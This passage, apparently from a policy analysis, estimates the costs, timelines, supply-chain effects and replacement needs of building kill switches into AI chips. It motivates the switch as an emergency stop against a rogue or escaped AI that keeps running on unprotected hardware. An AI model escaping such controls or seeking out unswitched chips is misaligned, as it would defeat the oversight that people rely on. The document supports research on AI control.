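Because the industry is growing so fast, a switch in every new chip would soon cover most of the world's computing power even without a retrofit. Suppose that from some date every new chip has the switch, and that total computing power doubles every *d* months. If no old chips are retired, the amount without a switch stays the same while the total grows. After *t* months, the share without a switch is

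2<sup>−*t*/*d*</sup>

Epoch AI once estimated, from NVIDIA chips alone, that computing power had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019, doubling every ten months. Its later estimate for several chipmakers gave a doubling time of seven months, but included the rush to buy chips after ChatGPT's release. Its latest, from October 2026, is nine months. This is based on the computing power added each quarter, which had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. That is the growth of new sales, not of the total, but if sales keep growing at a steady rate, the total will eventually grow at the same rate.

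If total computing power doubled every nine months, the share without a switch would fall to 40% after one year, 21% after 20 months and 2.5% after four years. Recent sales suggest that the 40% figure is realistic. Epoch AI estimates that companies had bought about 6.9 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2024 and about 20 million by the end of 2025. If every chip sold in 2025 had carried a switch, about 34% of the computing power would have lacked one at the end of that year.

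The four-year figure is less certain, because growth may slow. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown but cannot distinguish them from chance or from a lull before NVIDIA's next generation of chips. Electricity supply could also limit growth. Doubling every nine months, computing power would grow about fortyfold in four years. Even if chips kept becoming 40% more energy-efficient each year, as Epoch AI says leading chips have, data centres would need about ten times as much electricity as they do now. If computing power doubled every 18 months instead, 16% of it would still lack a switch after four years.

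The formula also assumes that every manufacturer takes part. Huawei sold about 4% of the computing power bought in 2025. If it kept that share and never added the switch, about 6% of computing power would lack one after four years, instead of 2.5%. That figure could never fall below 4%, even after all the old chips were retired.

A shrinking percentage of chips without the switch is reassuring for export controls, which aim to keep rivals from getting too much of the world's computing power. It is less reassuring for an emergency stop, because a rogue AI could keep running on the old chips if there were enough of them, however small their share of the world's supply. If 50 million H100-equivalents lacked the switch when it became standard, 50 million would still lack it four years later, though they would be only about 2.5% of a total of about 2 billion.

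The number of GPUs without the switch would also grow while engineers developed the new chips. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for developing metering hardware of this kind. At the current pace, the number of GPUs in use could quadruple in 18 months. This growth is the best argument for a firmware retrofit, despite the retrofit's weaknesses. Petrie thought that a fairly robust version of the firmware might take six months, and chips sold before the new hardware is ready could ship with it.

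The total computing power of GPUs without the switch would fall only when owners retired old ones faster than anyone made new ones without it. Owners retire chips slowly. The median time from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years for leading designs since NVIDIA's V100, according to Epoch AI, and chips stay in wide use after that. A company can also sell its old GPUs, perhaps to a buyer who is harder to find.

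A government that wanted the old chips gone would have to buy and scrap them or offer new ones in exchange. An exchange could be relatively cheap for the oldest models. The roughly 900,000 A100s on Epoch AI's list cost their buyers nearly $11 billion, while about 112,000 of NVIDIA's B300s, at $43,000 each, would provide the same computing power for $4.8 billion. The price would be much less attractive for chips bought last year, which make up most of the installed base.

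## What it would cost to design and make new chips with the switch

Designing the switch into a new chip avoids most of the work of a retrofit. Nobody has to find the chip, take it offline or open the server around it. Instead, the chipmaker pays for engineering, silicon and testing, and somebody has to run a licensing service for as long as the chip stays in use. Some of these costs arise once for each chip design and the rest with every chip, so the cost per chip depends heavily on how many the company sells:

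cost per chip = (design and verification + masks + audits) / number of chips + extra area + lost yield + secure packaging + key installation + licensing service

Masks are the patterned plates a factory uses to print a circuit onto silicon. Lost yield means chips the factory has to scrap because of the switch.

### The extra chip area

The extra area is the easiest part to estimate. Petrie allows up to 40,000 transistors for each of his security blocks. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, the calculation is:

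10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

400 million / 80 billion = 0.5%

This is a share of the transistors, and the share of the area could be slightly different because some circuits are denser than others.

Forzani's Princeton thesis reports that its cryptographic module takes up less than one part per million of a GPU's area, far less than Petrie's 0.5%, or 5,000 parts per million. Redundancy accounts for nearly all of the gap, because Forzani's figure is for a single module. One of Petrie's blocks would take up half a part per million of an H100, which is close to Forzani's figure.

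The circuits that slow a chip down are small too. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) presents designs for four throttles for a chip like NVIDIA's A100. Three would each need about 5,000 to 11,000 flip-flops, which are circuits that store one bit, and the fourth would need none. Even at 30 transistors per flip-flop, the largest would use about six millionths of an A100's 54 billion transistors. Ma and Forzani adapted circuits that chipmakers already know how to build and test, and avoided changing the part of the GPU that does the arithmetic because that would cost more. Their counts leave out the circuit that would check whether an order to slow down was genuine.

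Ansari objects that 40,000 transistors per block "appears tight" once designers add protective circuitry such as glitch detectors, cryptography that always takes the same amount of time, and random masking, which makes the chip's power use less revealing. Checking signatures takes about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors. That leaves about 4,000 for the random number generator, the usage counter, the function that the block controls and any protective circuitry. Experience with smartcards and payment terminals suggests that this circuitry takes up chip area, uses power and adds design work.

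Part of this protection is for hiding secrets, and Petrie's main design keeps no secrets on the chip, so the objection applies more strongly to his variants with secret keys. Glitch detectors would still be useful in every version. If protection made every block five times larger, 10,000 blocks would take up 2.5% of an H100. A designer could also stay at 0.5% by using 2,000 blocks, which is still a lot of circuits to disable one by one.

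The silicon dies that do the computing are a small part of what a GPU costs to make. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that the two main dies account for $900 of the roughly $6,400 total. Memory costs $2,900, packaging $1,100, and packages that fail about $1,000. A Raymond James analyst estimated a similar total of around $6,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says Blackwell GPU to cost $30,000*. The reported selling price is $30,000 to $40,000.

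If security blocks took up 0.5% of both B200 dies, the extra silicon would cost $4.50. Larger dies also fail more often. If defects fall at random, the share of working dies is roughly

e<sup>−*DA*</sup>

where *A* is the area of the die and *D* is the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI's central assumption is that 60% of dies work. At that yield, 0.5% more area would spoil about another quarter of a percent of them, which brings the cost to about $7 per GPU. With blocks five times larger, it would be about $35. These figures assume $17,000 for a wafer, the silicon disc from which the factory cuts the dies. At $22,000, the high end of Epoch AI's range for the newer 3-nanometre process, they would be about 30% higher.

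The area the switch takes up could cost more in lost performance than in silicon. Each B200 die measures about 800 mm², close to the roughly 858 mm² that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, so designers might have to leave something out to make room. If the chip lost 0.5% of its performance and buyers paid proportionally less, a $35,000 GPU would sell for $175 less, 25 times the cost of the switch's silicon.

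### What each part would add

Designing an advanced chip costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but a switch would account for only part of that. The best-known estimate, from the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS), is $725 million for a 2nm chip. That includes about $314 million for software and $154 million for verification (checking that the design does what it should), according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*.

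The estimate is probably too high for an established chipmaker. It assumes a company with no existing designs to reuse, according to TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag*. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost?* questions IBS's earlier figure of $542 million for a 5-nanometre chip, because at that price only two or three such chips would be in production. But a GPU generation is a much larger project than the chip in IBS's estimate. NVIDIA's chief executive put the company's spending on its modern GPU architectures and designs at over $10 billion.

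The table below assumes that designing and verifying the switch would cost $150 million, about as much as IBS allows for verifying an entire 2-nanometre chip. This is meant to be a high estimate. According to *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), only 20% to 30% of the circuit description in most modern chips is original work. The rest consists of older designs and ready-made blocks from outside suppliers. A security block could be one of these ready-made blocks, and a company could reuse it in later generations, although each new factory process would need a new layout.

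If the switch is in the design from the beginning, its circuits share the masks the chip needs anyway. The company needs another set only if it has to correct a fault in the switch after the first chips come back from the factory. Wong and colleagues estimate that an advanced mask set costs tens of millions of dollars, so the table includes $40 million for one extra set. It also includes $30 million for independent audits.

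The recurring costs are less certain. The table assumes that faults in the switch ruin one finished GPU in 200, and that a tamper-resistant enclosure costs $200, as much as the parts for a server controller in a retrofit. Petrie's blocks could work without the enclosure, which he lists only as an extra protection.

Installing keys should be cheap in Petrie's main design because the public key is part of the circuit and is the same on every chip made with those masks. But he also recommends using different keys for different batches, to limit the damage if someone steals a key, and each new key would need at least one new mask. In his variant without cryptography, each block holds its own 10,000 secret bits, so a chip with 10,000 blocks would hold 100 million. The factory would have to write them in a secure facility, and for five million chips the authority would have to guard about 60 terabytes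 of secrets. The table allows $10 per chip for keys.

If 20 million chips had 10,000 blocks each and every block needed two licences a day, the licensing service would have to sign 400 billion licences a day, or 4.6 million a second. It would need about 460 secure signing devices if each handled 10,000 licences a second. At $50,000 each, the devices would cost $23 million, which is little for a system of this size. Staff, backup sites and customer support would probably cost more. The table assumes a total of $100 million a year for five years, or $5 per chip per year. For comparison, Ansari reports an estimate of less than $1 million over several years for a service that only checks where chips are, though chips would keep working if that service failed.

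The first column of figures uses a volume of 4.75 million, the midpoint of Epoch AI's range for total Blackwell shipments. The second shows the cost for a company that sells 100,000 chips of one design.

| Part of the cost | Assumption | Per chip, 4.75 million sold | Per chip, 100,000 sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and verification | $150 million | $32 | $1,500 |
| Extra mask set | $40 million | $8 | $400 |
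| Independent audits | $30 million | $6 | $300 |
| Extra chip area | 0.5% of both dies | $7 | $7 |
| Lost yield | 0.5% of finished GPUs | $32 | $32 |
| Secure packaging | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Installing keys | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Licensing service | $5 a year for five years | $25 | $25 |
| Total | | $320 | $2,474 |

For a company the size of NVIDIA, $320 would be about 5% of what a B200 costs to make and less than 1% of its price. Most of the $320 is for the enclosure, and without it the total falls to $120. These figures are rough, but the cost of making an ordinary B200 is even more uncertain. Epoch AI's estimate for the cost of failed packages alone ranges from $420 to $1,700.

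At 100,000 chips, one-off costs account for almost 90% of the total cost, and design and verification alone make up most of the total. A rule requiring a switch in every AI chip would therefore be much harder on small designers than on NVIDIA or Google, unless all designers could use the same block and share the cost of verifying it.

### Why a small circuit can still be expensive

The table assumes that the switch neither slows the chip nor delays its launch. Either could cost more than everything in the table combined.

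A chip works in steps timed by a clock, and every signal has to arrive before the next tick. At 5 billion ticks a second, a signal has 0.2 billionths of a second to arrive. The slowest path on the chip therefore limits the clock speed. The chip can check signatures in the background, but each security block also has to confirm that some allowance is left before it lets an operation through, which adds a small delay. Even if designers put the blocks where a delay matters least, placing thousands of them could complicate the layout, as Petrie acknowledges. If the clock had to run 1% slower and buyers paid 1% less as a result, a $35,000 GPU would sell for $350 less.

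Testing is difficult because the switch must neither let an unlicensed chip run nor stop a licensed one. Designers must also show that no route through the chip avoids the blocks, because otherwise an attacker could write software that uses only the unguarded parts. Verification already takes up to 70% of the effort in some chip projects, according to Wong and colleagues. Mixing several kinds of block on one chip, as Petrie suggests, would add to this work because each kind needs its own verification.

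Petrie's blocks would also complicate factory testing, because a chip that contains them won't work properly without licences. The chipmaker, the packaging plant and the server assembler all power up the chip to test it, so each would need a supply of licences or a special test mode that skips the check. A test mode would be quicker, but an attacker would look for it before anything else.

An outside auditor would also have to confirm that the factory made the chip as designed. Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart a sample of finished chips and photographing their circuits. Destroying 1,000 B200s would waste chips that cost about $6.4 million to make, well within the $30 million in the table. The audit itself is harder than paying for the destroyed chips. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ways to check chips from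 design to manufacture and found that no single technique gives enough protection. An auditor would need to combine several, and the chipmaker would have to let outsiders examine some of its most valuable designs.

The largest cost could come from delay. Synopsys (2025), which sells chip-design software, reports that at least 58% of custom chips needed another version in 2024 because of problems with the first. Wong and colleagues write that the first version of an advanced chip rarely goes into production, and that each new version adds months. They estimate that a three-month delay costs billions of dollars. Even at $2 billion, a delay would add $420 to the cost of each of 4.75 million chips, more than the $320 for everything in the table. A company could lower this risk by fixing the switch's faults in the same revision as other faults, but only if it found them all in time.

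Lost yield could also cost more than the table suggests. Packaging bonds the dies to the memory, and if the package fails, the factory can't recover the dies or the memory. Industry leaders consistently named manufacturing capacity for AI chips as the bottleneck in 2026, according to CNAS (2026). When a company can sell every chip it makes, each failure loses it a sale, so losing one B200 in 200 would cost $175 for every chip made, instead of $32.

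A fault discovered after the sale could be worse. By the same calculation as for the retrofit, an hour of a $35,000 B200's time is worth about $2. If a flaw in the switch stopped all 4.75 million chips for one day, their owners would lose about $230 million of computing time, more than the whole assumed cost of designing, correcting and auditing the switch. The owners' customers might lose much more. Petrie expects that the techniques chipmakers use for other ready-made blocks would reduce this risk. But an outage caused by the switch might also involve an outside authority's software, which isn't true of most other blocks. The chipmaker, the authority and the buyers would have to agree in advance who pays, and insurers would have very little experience to help them set a premium.

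### How long development and deployment would take

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024) gives the most widely used estimate of how long it would take to develop a protected security module for every high-performance data-centre AI chip. Leading firms already had parts of such a module. The paper estimates that they could develop the rest in as little as 18 months, but might need up to four years, mainly because of the protection against physical tampering. Ansari reports that it would take a further four years before enough chips in use had the module.

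If serious work began in December 2026, development would finish between mid-2028 and the end of 2030. Deployment would take another four years, ending between mid-2032 and late 2034.

The estimate assumed a committed effort by leading firms, and the 18 months would already have passed if they had started when it came out. No working prototype exists, but the large chipmakers have not publicly attempted the work, so the optimistic end of the range is untested rather than disproved.

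Some work on tamper protection has begun elsewhere. The blog post *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* mentions products from Tamper Sec and Earendil and suggests taking about a year off the timeline for the most secure version, though this estimate is very uncertain. That would move the latest estimated date for finishing development from December 2030 to December 2029. The post also warns that chipmakers might have to start again if they wanted to build the protection fully into their own designs.

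According to Synopsys, AI chip designers now release a new generation every 12 months, down from every 18 to 24. A switch that misses one generation can therefore go into the next one sooner. But each chip still takes several years to develop, so companies have to work on several generations at once to release one every year. At some point in each project, the designers freeze the circuit description and afterwards allow only bug fixes. If the switch isn't ready by then, it has to go into a later generation. *Automatic Implementation of Secure Silicon*, a page from the US defence research agency DARPA, calls adding security to a finished design "nearly impossible".

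The steps between the final design and the first sale are hard to shorten. Manufacturing the wafers takes three to four months, and Epoch AI assumes that another eight to 14 weeks pass before the finished chips are on sale. The total is five to seven months, not counting time to test the first chips or correct faults. Annual releases also leave less time for the extra verification a switch would need. An older estimate, from DARPA programme manager Serge Leef in I-Connect007's *DARPA Seeks to Make Scalable On-Chip Security Pervasive*, was that making a chip secure doubles its design time. He was referring to much simpler designs that take six to nine months, so the ratio may not apply to a modern GPU.

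Faster growth in computing power makes more difference to deployment. If the world's AI computing power keeps doubling every nine months and every new chip has the switch, about 80% of it will be covered after 20 months. Counting 80% coverage as complete, deployment would finish between early 2030 and the summer of 2032, more than two years earlier than under the four-year estimate. If growth slowed to a doubling every 18 months, reaching 80% would take 40 months, much closer to that estimate.

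Because of these lead times, a government would have to order the switch before an emergency began. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* makes the same point about hardware controls in general and concludes that research on them "cannot be purely reactive". CNAS suggests installing the security features early and leaving them unused until a government needs them. With a security module that can start requiring licences later, this would postpone most of the cost of the licensing service. The approach would not work for Petrie's blocks as he describes them, because the service would have to be running before the factory could test the first chip.

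## How the chip supply chain would be disrupted

A rule requiring a kill switch in every new GPU would apply to an industry that is already making as many chips as it can. In late 2026, every stage from lithography to server assembly had more orders than it could fill, so if the switch slowed any stage, fewer chips would be made. Triggering a switch that destroys GPUs would disrupt supply far more, because the same factories would have to replace the whole installed base.

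### Where the chips come from

Designers such as NVIDIA depend on a chain of suppliers, and most stages have one dominant company. ASML is the only manufacturer of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the most advanced circuits, according to International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). ASML (2026) put its capacity at around 65 standard EUV machines for 2026 and planned to add 30% in 2027, which would make about 85. It sold 17 in the third quarter for €4.1 billion, or roughly €240 million each (Tom's Hardware, *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026). ASML expects demand to exceed its planned supply in both 2027 and 2028.

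Most of the machines for advanced processors go to TSMC and its few competitors. TSMC had 72.5% of contract chipmakers' sales in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC, according to TrendForce figures in The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). These shares cover all kinds of chips, and TSMC dominates AI chips even more. Market analyst Zavier Wong told AFP that "every leading AI chip still runs through its factories," in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). Intel could become an alternative. By July 2026 it was using ASML's newest EUV machines in volume production, though for PC processors, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026).

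The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that AI chips take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027. It doesn't expect TSMC to catch up with demand for at least two years, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026). TSMC plans to start production at its second Arizona factory in the third quarter of 2027 and at an extra 3-nanometre factory in Tainan in the first half of 2028, according to UDN's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026).

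A GPU also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. SK Hynix makes more than half of it. Analysts expect the industry to meet only about 60% of demand by the end of 2027 (Maruccia, *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*). SK Hynix has already committed more than half of its 2027 and 2028 production capacity under long-term agreements. It warns that the memory shortage could last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*).

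Advanced packaging, for which TSMC's main process is called CoWoS, then joins the processor to the memory. Industry estimates in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* put CoWoS capacity at just over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026, with a target of 227,000 in 2027. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026) reports a slower expansion, from 130,000 at the end of 2026 to 260,000 at the end of 2028. All of TSMC's packaging lines are in Taiwan, so it has to fly wafers there from Arizona for packaging. Testing is becoming a bottleneck too. A Blackwell GPU reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as one from NVIDIA's previous generation, and its successor, Rubin, could take up to seven times as long.

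Foxconn assembles about 40% of the world's AI servers and hopes to reach half within a couple of years, according to Observer's *Foxconn Chairman Young Liu Wants to Build Half the World’s A.I. Servers* (2026). Its factories have no free capacity for at least the next 18 months, according to TechRadar's *Foxconn reveals bid to grab 50% of the global AI server market*. With so few suppliers, a delay at one would hold up almost everyone's chips.

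### What a mandate would do to production

The proposed US Chip Security Act would allow 180 days to add location verification to chips, but major design and manufacturing changes typically take two to three years, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Chipmakers might meet the deadline with a firmware update that checks a chip's location, but they could not build a kill switch into the circuit in that time.

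When a government announced the rule, chips equivalent to 16 to 23 million H100s would already be in factories, packaging plants and warehouses, given production of roughly 3.3 million H100-equivalents a month and five to seven months between the start of manufacturing and the first sale. None of these chips would have the circuit. At the price of NVIDIA's B300, about $17,000 per H100-equivalent, they would sell for $280 billion to $390 billion once finished. Manufacturers could install a firmware lock on some of them before sale, but if the law required a circuit, the stock would be worthless wherever the law applied.

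The US government disrupted chip sales on a smaller scale in April 2025, when it told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to sell the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. NVIDIA took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for unsold stock and supplies it had agreed to buy. It also reported $2.5 billion in sales it could not ship, and expected to lose about $8 billion more the next quarter. That rule affected one model in one country, and the government reversed it within months. A ban on AI chips without a switch would apply to every such model in every participating country, and chipmakers would have no other large market for them.

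Chipmakers would also produce slightly fewer of the first chips with the switch. Security blocks taking up 0.5% of the silicon would reduce the number of working dies per wafer by about 0.75%. With production lines full, chipmakers could not buy extra wafers to make up for this, and the world would lose about 300,000 H100-equivalents a year out of 40 million.

Testing could disrupt supply more. If test equipment were the bottleneck and checking the switch added 5% to each chip's test time, output would fall by nearly 5%, or 1.9 million H100-equivalents a year. TSMC could make up for lost processors by using capacity that now makes phone chips. SemiAnalysis calculates that a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers now used for smartphones would yield about 700,000 Rubin GPUs. But more wafers wouldn't help if test equipment were the limit, and the extra GPUs would need memory and packaging, which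 are also scarce.

### A sudden ban or a phase-in

Suppose a government banned the sale of all AI chips without a built-in switch, and the industry needed 18 months to develop compliant ones, the low end of the estimate Ansari cites. If output would otherwise have stayed flat, the world would go without about 60 million H100-equivalents. If computing power would otherwise have kept doubling every nine months, the loss would be about 150 million. Even the lower figure is more than the roughly 50 million in use at the end of 2026.

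If the government instead required the switch only starting with the next suitable product generation, companies would make and sell those 60 to 150 million chips without it. This phase-in would avoid the shortage, but an escaped AI would have two to four times as much unprotected hardware to run on by the time the first compliant chip appeared. If development took four years instead of 18 months, both options would be much worse.

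Few governments would choose the sudden ban unless they thought the danger was close, and the damage would spread well beyond chip designers. The Bank of Korea estimated in October 2026 that South Korea's exports could fall short of earlier forecasts by up to $100 billion if large US technology companies merely curbed their infrastructure spending. That is almost a tenth of the country's exports for the year, which were on track to exceed $1 trillion. After a ban, TSMC would have to find other customers for more than half of its 3-nanometre output. Server assemblers could run short of cash, because they pay for components before customers pay for the finished machines. Foxconn's operations used about $3.8 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026, even though its profits rose.

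A ban could also leave the industry with less capacity when compliant chips were ready. TSMC, SK Hynix and ASML are expanding because customers have promised to buy. If those customers stopped buying for 18 months, some of the new factories would probably open late.

A compromise would require a firmware lock on new chips within about six months, and the hardware switch from the first chip generation whose design can still be changed. The firmware lock gives weaker protection than the switch, but it would let chips keep shipping. This looks better than a sudden ban or a phase-in with no interim protection, provided Petrie's rough six-month estimate for the firmware is right.

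The disruption would also depend on how the law defined its cut-off date. A rule based on the date of sale would leave chipmakers with finished chips they couldn't sell. A rule based on the date of manufacture would let them sell those chips, but it would also give them a reason to make as many chips of the old design as possible before the deadline. If the rule applied only to new designs, a company could avoid it by selling an old design for years, so the law would also need a final date for old designs.

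Buyers would try to order before whichever date the law used, as electronics companies already do when they expect trouble. Makers of TVs and PCs stocked up early in the second quarter of 2026, which tightened supply on older production lines, according to TrendForce's analysis in UDN's *研調：台積電第2季晶圓代工市占72.5%創新高穩居龍頭 擴大和三星差距* (2026). In the third quarter, designers of consumer chips kept ordering because they feared a squeeze on capacity and expected prices to rise.

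Advanced chip production lines are full, so ordering AI chips before the deadline would mainly raise prices and change who gets them, rather than increase the number made without a switch. TSMC is reportedly considering charges for 2027 that could raise some costs by up to 25% for customers who want more than their original allocation. A rich company could pay that to get chips without a switch before the deadline, but a university probably couldn't.

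### Buyers who look elsewhere

A country that did not want foreign officials to be able to shut down its data centres might look for another supplier. CSIS argues that even location checks could push buyers from US chip designers to European or Israeli ones. It compares this to Spain, Portugal and Switzerland reconsidering purchases of the American F-35 fighter jet, partly because they worried about US control through its software. It also cites the Clipper chip, a US encryption device of the 1990s that would have given the government access to the keys. European and Asian companies responded by advertising alternatives without such access.

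These examples make the concern plausible, but they don't show how many sales a kill switch would lose. Buyers would also have trouble acting on the concern in 2026, because a European or Israeli designer would probably still need TSMC to make its most advanced chips, ASML's machines to print them and SK Hynix's memory to complete them. Buyers could not avoid the rule by changing designers if it applied at the factory instead of to US exporters.

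Manufacturers might also prefer to sell the same chip everywhere, because a version without the switch would need its own masks, testing and stock. Joseph Wolff, who founded the server company eRacks Systems, told Observer that component makers often build for their biggest orders, so the designs the largest buyers choose tend to spread to everyone else. A switch accepted by the biggest US cloud companies could reach countries that had never agreed to it, unless they paid for a separate version.

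China is the exception, because it has its own chip designers and factories. SMIC's sales grew 20% in the second quarter of 2026, though largely from consumer electronics and chips that support AI servers. According to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, which argues for halting AI development, even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to replicate the whole advanced supply chain. A mandate would give China another reason to try. The short-term loss of customers therefore looks modest, but the mandate would have to last as long as dangerous AI remained possible, which may be longer than China needs to build its own supply chain.

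### Replacing the world's AI chips

A destructive switch would leave the factories standing, so the time needed to recover depends on how quickly they could rebuild the stock of chips. Let *S* be the computing power of all AI chips in use, and suppose it has been doubling every *d* months. Ignoring retired chips, the factories add this much each month:

*S* × ln 2 / *d*

If the switch destroyed everything and production continued at that rate, replacing it would take

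*S* / (*S* × ln 2 / *d*) = *d* / ln 2

months. For a doubling time of ten months, the answer is 14.4 months. For the more recent estimate of nine months, it is 13. Dividing 50 million H100-equivalents by monthly sales of 3.3 million gives 15 months, so the formula agrees reasonably well with the sales estimates.

If the world's computing power doubles every *d* months, the world would need *d* / ln 2 months after the shutdown just to regain the computing power it had before. Without the shutdown, computing power would have grown by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7, in that time.

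The calculation assumes that output stays constant, that the factories keep working and that nobody argues over who gets the new chips. The table shows how the result changes with output. In the last column, output keeps growing as it would have without the shutdown, so the replacement time is *d*.

| Doubling time before the shutdown | Output falls by half | Output stays constant | Output keeps growing |
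|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 20 months | 10 months | 7 months |
| 9 months | 26 months | 13 months | 9 months |
| 10 months | 29 months | 14.4 months | 10 months |
| 18 months | 52 months | 26 months | 18 months |

Chip production would likely grow somewhat if the factories are unharmed, because TSMC and SK Hynix are already expanding. An emergency could not speed up these expansions much, because packaging equipment takes up to eight months to arrive and ASML can build only a limited number of lithography machines. Governments could order factories to make AI chips instead of phone chips, but the supply of memory and packaging would limit the benefit.

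Chip production also depends on GPUs. Before a factory can print a chip, engineers have to calculate how light will bend around the patterns on each mask. In 2024 NVIDIA announced that TSMC was putting its GPU software for this work into production and claimed that 350 H100 systems could replace 40,000 CPU-based systems. If the switch destroyed those GPUs, TSMC could keep printing existing designs with the masks it already had, but new masks would take much longer to make. That delay would be a serious problem if the emergency had revealed a flaw in the chips, because factories could make only the flawed version until the new masks were ready.

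A small reserve might prevent this. At eight GPUs per system, as in NVIDIA's standard H100 server, 350 systems contain 2,800 GPUs, a tiny fraction of the installed base. TSMC could keep that many spares switched off and disconnected, as long as they were not designed to destroy themselves when they lost power. GPUs inside factory equipment would need their own exemption or spares. If a wafer-inspection machine stopped working, the production line might stop too, and the assumption that factories are undamaged would be wrong even though the buildings were intact.

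Logistics could slow the recovery too. A single GPU may need wafers from Arizona, memory from South Korea, packaging in Taiwan and assembly in a fourth country. Most freight and customs software runs on CPUs, so shipments would probably continue. But any company that relied on an AI system for planning would have to go back to older methods when orders were most urgent.

The new chips might not fit into the old machines. Wolff describes the largest current systems as racks of GPUs built and liquid-cooled as one unit. An owner whose chips were two generations old might have to replace the rack too. Foxconn and other assemblers would then have to rebuild much of the world's server stock when their order books were already full.

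Deciding who gets the first chips would be very contentious. Large buyers have long-term contracts with memory makers and would want deliveries on the agreed terms. Governments might want hospitals, weather services and the military to come first. Taiwan, South Korea and the United States each control a stage of production that the others need, so any of them could hold back supplies to get chips sooner. The formula counts a chip as replaced when it leaves the factory, even if a dispute over allocation then keeps it in a warehouse for three months.

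### Services that would stop

The first losses would be AI services such as chatbots, coding assistants and image generators. Foxconn's orders for AI servers come mainly from AI developers and cloud companies, and TechRadar reports that government agencies and conventional businesses have yet to adopt the technology extensively. These orders understate how much other organisations depend on AI, because many rent computing power or use AI through someone else's software. Ordinary websites, email and databases run mostly on CPUs and would keep working, apart from features that call an AI model.

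*If Anyone Builds It* argues that AI accounts for the vast majority of AI-chip use, because NVIDIA's recent revenue growth from AI is far larger than its earlier revenue. This is a reasonable estimate of how the chips are used, but it does not measure the importance of their other uses, which include physics and weather simulations.

Scientific computing depends on GPUs. The three fastest supercomputers in the world in 2025 all belonged to US national laboratories and got most of their speed from GPUs. One of them, El Capitan, simulates nuclear weapons so that the United States can maintain them without test explosions. MeteoSwiss, Switzerland's national weather service, has run its forecasting model on GPUs since 2016. If a kill switch destroyed those chips, MeteoSwiss would have to run a coarser forecast on CPUs or rely on forecasts from neighbouring countries.

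The evidence that a kill switch would disrupt medicine is weaker. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, most of them for reading scans. Authorisation doesn't show that hospitals depend on these devices, and a radiologist can usually read a scan without one. Many also run on small processors inside the hospital, which a switch limited to data-centre chips would not affect. Drug researchers could lose more, since they use large computers to simulate how molecules move.

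Ansari lists such molecular simulations and financial modelling among the jobs that can be hard to tell apart from AI training by their power consumption. Finance therefore uses heavy computing, but this doesn't show that payments or stock exchanges would stop without GPUs. A bank that had moved its risk calculations or fraud checks to GPUs would have to slow down or accept more risk until it could move them back. The disruption would be worse if the bank had not kept its older system.

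### How large the loss could be

Replacing 50 million H100-equivalents at $17,000 each would cost about $850 billion. Owners would also lose computing time while they waited for replacements. If these arrived steadily over 13 months, an average of half the computing power would be missing during that period. At $1 per H100-equivalent per hour, the lost time would be worth another $240 billion, bringing the total to about $1.1 trillion.

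This total is more likely to be too low than too high. It is based on what the hardware costs per hour of computing, but customers often get more value from that hour than they pay for it. It also leaves out new racks, lost growth and harm from interrupted services. However, some of the destroyed chips would have been near the end of their lives, and their owners would get new ones in exchange.

The chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 is the best-known precedent. Carmakers cancelled chip orders early in the pandemic, and chipmakers gave the capacity to electronics companies. When car sales recovered, too little capacity was left for carmakers. A US Commerce Department survey found that the typical chip buyer's stock had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated in September 2021 that carmakers would build 7.7 million fewer vehicles that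 year, a little under a tenth of normal production, and lose $210 billion in revenue.

World chip sales grew by 26% in 2021, even during the shortage. Car factories stood idle because the chips had gone to other companies, and many of the missing parts cost only a few dollars. Chips could be similarly misallocated after a shutdown. The shortage also shows that a disruption can last much longer than the event that caused it, because chip factories take years to expand.

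The pandemic chip shortage reduced the supply of new products, but drivers could keep using the cars they already had. A destructive kill switch would disable hardware already in use, all on the same day, so companies could not keep running old hardware for another year, as many did during the pandemic. The industry also has less spare capacity now. SK Hynix already expects its current shortage to last for years, so replacement orders would add to an existing backlog.

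A reversible lock would avoid most of this. At the same $1 an hour, locking all 50 million H100-equivalents for a day would cost about $1.2 billion in lost computing time. The lock would have to last about two and a half years to cost as much as destroying the chips.

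## How the switch could be defeated or fired wrongly

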